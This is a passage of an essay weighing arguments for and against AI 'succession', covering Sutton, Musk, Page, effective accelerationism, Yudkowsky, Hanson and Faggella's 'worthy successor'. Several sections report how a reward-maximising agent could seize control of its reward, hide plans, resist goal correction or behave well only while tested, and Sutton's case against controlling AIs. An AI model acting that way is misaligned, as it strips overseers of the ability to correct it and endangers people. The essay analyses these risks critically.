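Sutton gave a full account of his four-step argument in 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power over time. The result is succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans", so Sutton's successors may include people who have transformed themselves. Patel agreed with all four steps and still worried about the result, which is consistent because none of the steps is about whether succession would be good.

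Sutton starts with pride that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and says that building one would be a great success. He then asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding them. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton says the makers of a designed mind would understand it, so they could change it in new ways and at new speeds, and it could design other minds. He says it is "our choice" whether to celebrate such minds as offspring or recoil from them as strangers, though he finds it odd that people could choose something they feel so strongly.

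Sutton's contrast between copying and design fits neither today's AI, which its makers cannot fully explain, nor the AI he wants. An agent that learned continually from its own experience, as he recommends, would pick up most of its knowledge without its makers' help, much as a child does.

Sutton has held this view for years, with some changes of tone. In 2022 he told an audience at Amii, Alberta's machine intelligence institute, that the prize was to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, recorded for a conference in Shanghai, he said more bluntly that we should not resist succession, and quoted Moravec's advice to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a lecture at UCLA in February 2026, Sutton (2026) still calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development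 of the universe. But he no longer mentions bowing out, and one of his three main points is a political argument against "centralized control based on fear/safety". He had also told Patel that change should be voluntary.

### Whether anyone can stop it

Sutton argues that nobody will hold AI back because people disagree about how to run the world. But countries can agree on one thing while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. The treaty against biological weapons has a worse record, since the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme in violation of it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*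 describes a scenario by Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope in which coordination limits autonomous AI systems and people rely on AI tools instead.

A successionist can answer that the successes were easy cases. Chemical companies had substitutes for the gases, and few people want a clone, whereas almost everyone would like the cheaper goods and better medicine that AI could bring. A ban on advanced AI would also have to last forever, even as the computing power needed to break it became cheaper. These are good reasons to doubt a permanent ban but much weaker reasons to doubt a long delay, and Sutton says only that researchers will build advanced AI eventually. A fifty-year delay would let a large share of the people now alive live out their lives under human government.

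Musk uses the same premise to justify taking part. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of his October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, he said that no individual can halt the race, so the choice is between watching and joining. He is right about individuals, but each company that joins for this reason makes the race harder to stop, so the prediction comes true partly because competitors believe it.

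### Whether power follows intelligence

In human societies, power is only loosely related to intelligence. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not decide where it was dropped. People get power through offices, property and armies, and the law could deny all of these to machines, however intelligent they became. Successionists reply that the most intelligent human is only slightly more intelligent than the rest, and that laws need someone to enforce them. If AI systems come to do the policing, accounting and legal drafting, any law that limits them will depend on their cooperation. This is the drift into dependence that Kaczynski described. It makes legal limits fragile but not worthless, because people could decide early which jobs to keep for themselves.

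Developers might also build limits on power into an AI's design. Michael Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, explains why reinforcement learning makes this difficult. An agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can confidently do so, which requires blocking human control. Cohen suggests possible remedies, including pessimism (the agent acts as though the worst plausible outcome will follow), imitation of humans, and myopia (the agent cares only about reward in the near future). All of them appear to make the system less capable, so a developer who adopts them may lose to one who doesn't. Cohen concludes that countries would need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. Limiting power by design therefore depends on the kind of agreement that Sutton thinks is impossible.

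Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection to Sutton directly. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver of Google DeepMind suggested that people could correct a badly chosen reward as its effects became clear. For example, if they had told an agent to make paperclips, they could change its goal before it used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes replied that a capable agent would expect the correction and, because a new goal would mean fewer paperclips, would have reason to hide its plans or stop people from interfering.

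Sutton answers that control is the wrong aim. Mohammad Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports a 2023 discussion in Toronto at which Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best and asked who should have authority to set goals for machines. Sutton argued that AIs with their own goals might live with us, since people with different goals manage to live together. He would treat some AIs as citizens rather than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars, and he thought it unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he proposed "decentralized cooperation" in Shanghai in September 2025 and said that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it.

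The remark about motives proves little, because other people benefit from public calm. Sutton is right that central control is also dangerous, because whoever controlled every powerful AI would have power over everyone else. But humans cooperate partly because courts and police enforce their agreements, and partly because they need one another's work. If power goes to the most intelligent, the humans in Sutton's decentralised world will have as little to offer as Moravec's pensioners.

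At the Toronto discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google was more hopeful, saying that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans hunted both the moa and Steller's sea cow to extinction. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said his own aim was to avoid dominance. That is a decent aim, but he has not explained what would stop the most powerful party from dominating the others.

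### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The charge of speciesism entered the AI debate through a quarrel between Page and Musk, who were then close friends. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them argue at a party and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk a speciesist for treating silicon-based minds as inferior. Musk told the story to Tucker Carlson on Fox News in 2023, and Futurism used his words as a headline, *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*. Fortune (2023) quoted him recalling late-night talks at Page's house, which left him thinking that Page "was not taking AI safety seriously enough".

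The accounts differ on the date and on what Page was defending. Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, where Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would be the next stage of evolution. The New York Times, in December 2023, placed it at his 2015 birthday party and reported Page as saying that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources until the best won. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of an interview Musk gave Tablet magazine that December, contains his latest account. In it, Musk said the future must include humans and not only machine consciousness, Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which side Page was on. Musk calls this the last straw before he set up OpenAI, which fits 2015 better than 2013 because OpenAI began in December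 2015.

Page has not publicly confirmed the remark. He probably made it, since Tegmark was present and published his account six years before Musk's television interview. But Page has never set out the position in his own words, and a taunt at a party is poor evidence of his considered view.

The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word "speciesism" famous, argued that equal interests deserve equal weight whatever kind of body they occur in. If machines can suffer, then by his principle it is wrong to ignore their suffering because they are made of silicon. But the principle doesn't require anyone to make way for them. If a fleet with better ships and better science arrived from another continent and its crew took over the country, the inhabitants would have a complaint, because they had lives and institutions of their own and nobody consulted them. This complaint has nothing to do with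 species, since the invaders are human too. People displaced by machines could make the same complaint.

A successionist might reply that Musk wanted humanity to continue, which is more than fair treatment for people now alive, and that no living person loses anything if the inhabitants of the year 3000 are machines. This is right as far as it goes, because concern for existing people is compatible with a handover over many generations. Anyone who wants human rule to last indefinitely therefore needs a further argument. Bernard Williams gave one in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent, superior aliens who want to reorganise our affairs for the better, and thought that a human who sided with them should be asked, "Which side are you on?" For Williams, loyalty to humans does not need to be justified from a cosmic point of view, because there is no such point of view. Racists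 also appeal to loyalty, but Williams thought that they normally defend it with false claims about other people, which loyalty to humanity does not need. This distinction helps his argument, but it doesn't settle how much harm to other minds loyalty to humanity could excuse.

### The cosmic version

Schmidhuber, known for his early work on neural networks, expects AIs to leave Earth. He points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and that space is hostile to humans but suits robots. AIs that set their own goals will therefore go where most of the matter and energy is, he argues, and over billions of years will spread through the visible universe. He thinks they will find humans fascinating at first, because life is where they came from, but will lose interest once they understand us. His reasoning is that beings pay attention mainly to others they can compete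 or collaborate with, so clever AIs will pay attention to other clever AIs. He says humans will not remain the crown of creation, but can find grandeur in being a small part of a universe that is growing more complex.

Machines that lost interest in humans could still harm them, just as a builder with no interest in ants can destroy their nest by building a road over it. Schmidhuber's arithmetic does suggest that the Earth would offer such machines relatively little in the long run, but the first ones would start here and would need the Earth's factories and power stations to get anywhere else.

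In 2022, Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding statement of effective accelerationism. They argue from thermodynamics that matter with energy flowing through it tends to settle into arrangements that capture and dissipate more energy, and they see life, intelligence and markets as successive examples. They infer that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, which find more energy and convert more of it to use. In their view, people should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up. They profess no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence, and think that intelligence will have to move into nonbiological forms to spread to the stars.

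None of this makes the outcome good. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so if dissipating energy were the goal, a lifeless star would achieve it better than any civilisation. Verdon and bayeslord can answer that they care about the energy that intelligence converts into "utility", but their argument then depends on utility, and thermodynamics doesn't determine whose utility counts.

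The movement's public language soon softened. After Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023, Verdon described the goal as a larger civilisation, measured by the energy it produces and consumes. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen named both Beff Jezos and bayeslord as patron saints, but wrote of intelligent machines augmenting intelligent humans. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge could accept either description, though neither rules out a civilisation that keeps growing after humans are gone.

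### Inevitability and consent

Succession would not be good merely because it was inevitable, just as few people think death is good because everyone dies. Sutton does not quite claim otherwise. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he was asking how to feel about something unavoidable. Patel answered that the feeling should depend on the kind of successor. Future Nazis would be human, but that would be no reason to hand them power. A Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

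Sutton replied that he thinks the state of the world today is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. He warned against feeling entitled because we were here first, and thought people should attend to their own lives and families, which they can control far better than the universe. He said it would be "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one way, because others want it to go another way and the two sides would fight. But a company that builds successors to humanity also makes the future go one way for everybody, so by his standard ending human rule is aggressive too.

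Like Kelly, Patel compared AIs to children, whom good parents try to raise to be honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone agrees on. Patel said there are not, but that parents teach their children values anyway. Sutton then allowed that general principles might help, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. Individuals might choose whether to augment themselves, but if nobody can prevent the transfer of power, people who prefer human government cannot opt out.

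Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, estimates that approximately 8.3 billion people, nearly everyone alive, do not want machines to take over. The figure is rhetorical, but successionists have not shown that most people agree with them either. Sutton replied to Patel that most people have never had much influence over who controls nations or nuclear weapons. That is true, and many people object to having so little influence.

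A better reply is that inventors have never asked the world's permission. If every person had held a veto, there would have been no steam engine, so consent can't mean unanimity. But people who suffered from the factories could later form unions and pass laws, because humans still ran the state. Succession might leave people no way to correct it, which is a reason to require much broader agreement beforehand than for an ordinary invention.

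Some who insist on solving alignment first also want to hand over power. Torres reads *AI 2040*, a recent scenario for a good future with superintelligence, as ending with people willingly giving all power to trustworthy machines. Scott Alexander, who supports the scenario, wrote that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". On this view, people welcome succession only after checking that the successor can be trusted. This answers Patel's worry but leaves open the question of who gave permission.

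Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside raised a more practical danger in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They discussed Sutton and Schmidhuber under malicious use, because someone who believed AIs should displace humanity might deliberately release an uncontrolled one. Sutton has not proposed doing this, but a single reader who drew a different conclusion could do it.

### Musk's bootloader

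A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and hands control to it. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk tweeted his hope that we are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

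Torres collects reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, took it to mean that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more cautiously that Musk had recast his old warning while keeping his concerns about safety. The post better supports the cautious reading, since it defines success for a bootloader but leaves open whether humans survive. But in 2014 Musk had called for hope that we were not bootloaders, and he now described the role without regret.

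In the Tablet interview two months later, which 虎嗅网 translated, Musk said that humans should not leave the stage. He argued that they should remain as a backup, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is and humans have at least shown that they can cope with the Earth. His favourite future was that of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. That is still succession, because humans do not rule the Culture, though it is plainly not a wish for extinction. If the machines proved reliable, humans would no longer be needed as a backup, and Musk would need another reason to keep us, such as the liking for humanity he once professed to Page.

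### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, asked in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) why successionist ideas would catch on, whether or not they are true. Many people who build or follow AI believe that it is exciting and important but also that it might destroy everything they care about, and holding both beliefs is painful. An idea that relieves this pain will spread more easily, and successionism does so by presenting the replacement of humans as inevitable, desirable or even heroic. A researcher who adopts it can carry on with the same work and feel better about it. Successionism also draws on ideas already in circulation, including stories about machines as our children, low opinions of humanity and calls to widen the circle of moral concern.

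There is some sign of this in the industry. Torres quotes Jaron Lanier as saying that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to "wipe out people". Some of them, he says, think it is unethical to have human babies because their commitment should be to the AI of the future. Lanier is a longstanding critic, and his personal encounters don't establish how common these views are.

If Kulveit is right that successionism is most comforting to the people who build AI, its popularity among them is weak evidence that it is correct. Successionism could still be true even if Kulveit's account is entirely right, and Sutton could similarly argue that fear spreads for reasons unrelated to truth.

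## What would make a successor worth having: values and consciousness

Patel told Sutton that how people should feel about a successor depends on what kind it is. Most attempts to say what kind would be acceptable require either that it care about at least some of what humans care about or that it be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. A machine could meet one requirement without the other. It might be considerate but feel nothing, or it might be conscious but want things that humans would find pointless or horrible.

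### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, originally took the opposite view. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a mailing-list post he wrote at seventeen, he was sure that superhuman "Powers" would be ethical. If human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it, and if not, he wrote, "I - ethically speaking - don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms".

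He reasoned that most goals serve other goals. You cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop an itch, which bothers you only because of how you evolved. He expected that a mind that questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself, and that such a goal would hold for every mind. He concluded that a superintelligence would find the meaning of life and act on it.

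Two years later, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had not had "the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might involve turning everyone into raw material. He still saw an 85 percent chance that, above some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to win out over arbitrary ones. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he accepted that his work might end in a painful death for himself, the people he loved and everyone else. "Is it so horrible", he asked, "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater"? But in *Re: IA vs. AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he said he would oppose Moravec if Moravec advocated human extinction, just as he would oppose anyone who advocated human survival at all costs. He thought the first superintelligences should decide, because they would know more.

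*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented superintelligence for good. War and billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure". Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology as much as Joy did, but he drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to build a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological weapons could kill everyone.

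He later criticized his own argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility adds nothing to the value of any choice and cannot affect our decisions. He concluded that we may act as though life does have a meaning, and that since philosophers have failed to find it, we should build a machine clever enough to succeed. He thought anyone who objected that the machine would kill us must believe either that killing us is right, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the machine isn't wrong either.

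The argument leaves out the possibility that things can matter to humans without mattering to every possible mind. Yudkowsky says his error was that he "took a mysterious view of morality". He had treated "should" as a force that would move any mind able to understand it. But a machine could know exactly what people mean by "right", and predict their verdicts perfectly, without any motive to do what is right. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that his "folly broke" when he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, anything that steers the world towards a target, whatever that target is.

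### Whether value is fragile

By 2009 Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite of his teenage view. In *Value is Fragile*, he claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited from human morality shape it reliably and in detail. He would be happy with successors very unlike us, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share. But he thinks such a galaxy is a rare outcome that somebody has to aim for, and that people who expect it to appear by itself haven't noticed how much of their own taste they are assuming.

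He supports this by imagining minds that each lack one human value. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay its best experience until the end of time. If a mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, it will feel that it has made great discoveries while making none. A mind that values everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

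These examples show that a good future needs several things at once, but not that losing any one of them would make the future nearly worthless. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters would call the endlessly repeated experience a triumph, and most other people would call it a terrible waste but still better than a dead universe. Yudkowsky's claim is most convincing for goals picked almost at random, such as making paperclips. Creatures that evolved elsewhere, with pleasures, pains and companions of their own, would probably produce a future of intermediate value. So the important question is how far an AI's goals would be from human values.

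### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we should be less choosy about our successors. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AIs are "literally our descendants", so an instinct to fight them is an evolutionary mistake. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants', and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for the last ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs a tendency to value laughter, love, law and liberty, and AIs that build other AIs will tend to pass it on. Hanson imagines someone who wants to forbid space travel because people in space would one day outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. He says it is a mistake to take sides in a rivalry before one of the sides exists, when its members would be our own descendants.

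*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) disputes the claim, much of which depends on Hanson's definition. By that definition a teacher's pupils are also descendants, but few teachers would make them their heirs. Natural selection also has no moral authority. A couple who use contraception all their lives make an evolutionary mistake too, but this doesn't settle what they ought to do.

Hanson's argument from history doesn't depend on calling our successors "descendants". In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes how Hanson tries to treat fear of AI as one case of a general fear of changing values, with the move from foraging to farming as an earlier case. A forager used to sharing food and obeying nobody would have been appalled by kings, landlords and constant farm work, and a medieval farmer would be appalled by our lack of religion. This is value drift, and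 most of us are glad that our ancestors could not prevent it. If they had no right to determine our values, it is hard to see why we have a right to determine the values of the year 3000.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used the point against a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a mind tells you little about what it will want once it has new options. Evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, for example, but humans invented sucralose, which is sweet and has practically no calories. Hanson objects that human descendants will also change under selection and training, so by the same reasoning they too will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker.

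His answer works only if AIs are no more likely than human descendants to end up very different from us. Past generations drifted while sharing the same basic biology. Foragers, farmers and software engineers all feel pain and get bored, and most love their children, so a forager visiting a modern city could still recognise a wedding or a joke. An AI need not have any of these feelings. Hanson says he sees much less difference, because culture makes humans very pliable. But culture has never produced a generation indifferent to pain, though it has led people to burn heretics and to live as hermits.

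Some evidence supports Hanson. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they start much closer to us than a mind with random goals would. A reader commenting on Hanson's post quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders select dogs for friendliness and don't breed the dangerous ones, and developers likewise modify or withdraw AI systems that behave badly. This is a good reason to expect pleasant AIs as long as humans do the selecting, but they stop doing so at succession.

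AIs' values might also change faster than ours did. Hanson doesn't see why clock time should matter, rather than how much the creatures involved experience. If AIs live through a thousand years of thought between two of your birthdays, their values may change no faster, relative to their experience, than ours did. But you would see all of that change in a single year. If a region took 5,000 years to go from foraging to intensive farming, the change was spread over about 200 generations, and no forager had to live under the values at the end. Hanson (2012) himself argued, in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, that as change speeds up and lives get no shorter, each person sees more of it, and the old have more to dislike in younger generations who are also more powerful.

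History therefore weakens the case for preserving today's values for ever, but does little to reassure people who would be alive during the handover. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson also warns that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt, and that without a radical change of course it will probably collapse and give way to one that adapts better. If so, refusing to build AI would not save our values either. But an AI's ability to survive is a poor reason to want it as a successor. Joy had quoted Drexler's remark that runaway replicators might be "superior in an evolutionary sense, but this need not make them valuable".

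### A Disneyland without children

Joy's worry began in the hotel bar, where Searle objected to Kurzweil's prediction, arguing that robots could not be conscious. In Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes and passes back the shapes the rules prescribe, and the people take him for a native speaker. He understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise follows rules without understanding. He thought that brains produce consciousness through their biology, and that simulating a brain would not produce it, just as simulating a stomach would not digest a pizza.

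Critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand, even if the man doesn't. Chalmers's argument about the woman whose neurons are replaced one by one also counts against Searle. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than forty years.

Even if Searle was right, his objection did not fully answer Kurzweil's prediction. An unconscious machine could still design weapons, win contracts and take over an economy. That prospect is worse if Searle was right, because nobody would be there to benefit.

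Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes such a world, a society full of economic and technological marvels in which no one is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". Many theories of value imply that it is worthless. If only pleasure and suffering matter, it contains neither. If what matters is that beings get what they want, unconscious machines seem to have wants only in the sense that a thermostat does, and few people think a thermostat's wants matter morally. Yudkowsky wrote that a universe without witnesses "might as well not be", though he admitted that he didn't know whether an unconscious mind could make real discoveries.

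In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to compare a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. But he also held that the most valuable things by far are states of consciousness, such as enjoying beauty or the company of friends. On his view, a civilisation without consciousness could have some value, but only a small fraction of what ours has.

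If consciousness matters this much, people need to know which machines have it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier imagines each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around whatever deserves consideration. Drawing it too small makes people cruel, while drawing it too wide leads them to care for things that cannot benefit and neglect those that can. Lanier puts computers outside the circle and warns that when a machine seems to become more like a person, the person judging it may only have lowered the standard. Someone who wrongly believes a chatbot is conscious wastes a few hours of sympathy. The same mistake about a successor could leave the whole future to something that feels nothing, while the opposite mistake might mean enslaving billions of minds.

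In 2025 and 2026 most experts doubted that existing AI systems were conscious, but many thought that later ones might be. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in a study published in 2025. The median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist was 1 percent by 2024, 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in January 2026 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would rule out conventional computers however clever they became. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said a few weeks later that his company did not know whether its models were conscious. AI researchers have no special expertise in consciousness, but the survey shows that few of them consider the question closed.

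### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, has done more than anyone to turn these questions into a specification. He thinks people should develop advanced AI to create a mind so capable and wise that you would "gladly prefer" to have it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. His two main criteria for a worthy successor are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He leaves out human values because he believes that most of what is valuable in the universe is undiscovered, and that a mind restricted to human concerns would never find it.

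A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* gives an argument that supports Faggella. Anyone who says what makes humans valuable names a property that another being might have more of. The commenter suggests that unless you refuse to say what value is, you have to admit that replacing humans could in principle be best. But people don't value everything in this way. Parents would not swap their child for a cleverer, happier one, even though they could say what they love about their own. Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty against the charge of speciesism. Someone with this loyalty can agree with Faggella about which beings are valuable without wanting to make way for them.

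In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the idea in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 guests, including AI researchers and philosophers, heard three talks. According to the invitation, the event was about "posthuman transition", not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Faggella told a reporter that, if anything, he wanted AI progress to slow down until people were sure of the direction. He held another symposium in New York that September, where Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, dissented. Faggella's definition depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, but it includes no procedure for cases where people's preferences differ.

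Researchers also probably could not check the criteria in time. No instrument detects consciousness, and people usually infer it from what a being says and does. A language model is trained on many human descriptions of inner life, so it could produce a convincing one whether or not it had an inner life. Researchers can look inside a system for the structures that a theory of consciousness requires, but different theories require different structures.

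Wisdom is no easier to test. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and its behaviour under human supervision is weak evidence of what it would do without any. Autopoiesis, Faggella's second criterion, makes testing harder still. People could watch a system develop new abilities, but the more it remakes itself, the less any inspection can guarantee about what it will be like after they approve it.

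People could hand over power to machines gradually and take it back if something went wrong. This is much better than a single irreversible decision, and it would expose incompetence and some kinds of dishonesty. It would not reveal whether the machines were conscious, and it would stop working once people depended on them too heavily to take power back.

### Three futures compared

Suppose that in the year 3000 one of three civilisations fills the solar system. All three are equally rich and produce equally good science. The first consists of uploaded humans. The second consists of conscious AIs with alien values, who care intensely about things we would find incomprehensible. The third consists of unconscious AIs. The table gives the likely verdicts of five people in this debate. "Inferred" marks a verdict drawn from a person's general views because they have not addressed this particular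 case.

| | Uploaded humans | Conscious AIs with alien values | Unconscious AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | A loss: "our humanity may well be lost" | A loss, since such robots would not be our children (inferred) | A loss (inferred) |
| Kurzweil | Good, and roughly what he hopes for | A failure of merger, though perhaps not a worthless world (inferred) | He would doubt that such capable machines were unconscious (inferred) |
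| Yudkowsky, since 2009 | Good, if the uploads keep human values (inferred) | Good if merely strange, nearly worthless if an essential value is missing | Worthless |
| Hanson | Acceptable; he wrote a book, *The Age of Em*, about such a world | Acceptable, because descendants always differ | Unlikely, since he thinks joy is probably common; a loss if it happened (inferred) |
| Faggella | Worthy only if they keep developing beyond the human (inferred) | Possibly the best of the three (inferred) | Unworthy, because it fails his first criterion (inferred) |

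Only Joy rejects the uploads, although the bioconservatives would too. None of the five has a reason to want the unconscious economy. Hanson's case for AI descendants comes closest to allowing it, because his definition of a descendant doesn't include experience, and an unconscious machine could pass on our laws and markets as faithfully as a conscious one.

The serious disagreement is about conscious AIs with alien values. Nobody could reliably tell their civilisation from an unconscious one from outside, so anyone who aims for conscious successors risks getting unconscious ones. Suppose that a human future is worth 1, a future of conscious AIs is worth 10 because their experience is richer, and an unconscious future is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the AIs are conscious, handing over the future has an expected value of 10*p*, which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 10 percent. Someone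 who accepted these numbers would hand over the future at 11 percent, despite an 89 percent chance of leaving a universe without consciousness. If machine experience were worth a thousand times as much as ours, any probability above 0.1 percent would be enough.

Most people will take this as a reason to distrust the numbers. Even if the numbers are right, the calculation leaves out the option of waiting. A successor might last a billion years, and a century spent learning how to detect consciousness would take one ten-millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it even slightly improved the odds that the successor is conscious. Waiting is therefore the better choice by Faggella's own values, unless Sutton is right that somebody will build the successor anyway, or the young Yudkowsky was right that humans will destroy themselves first.
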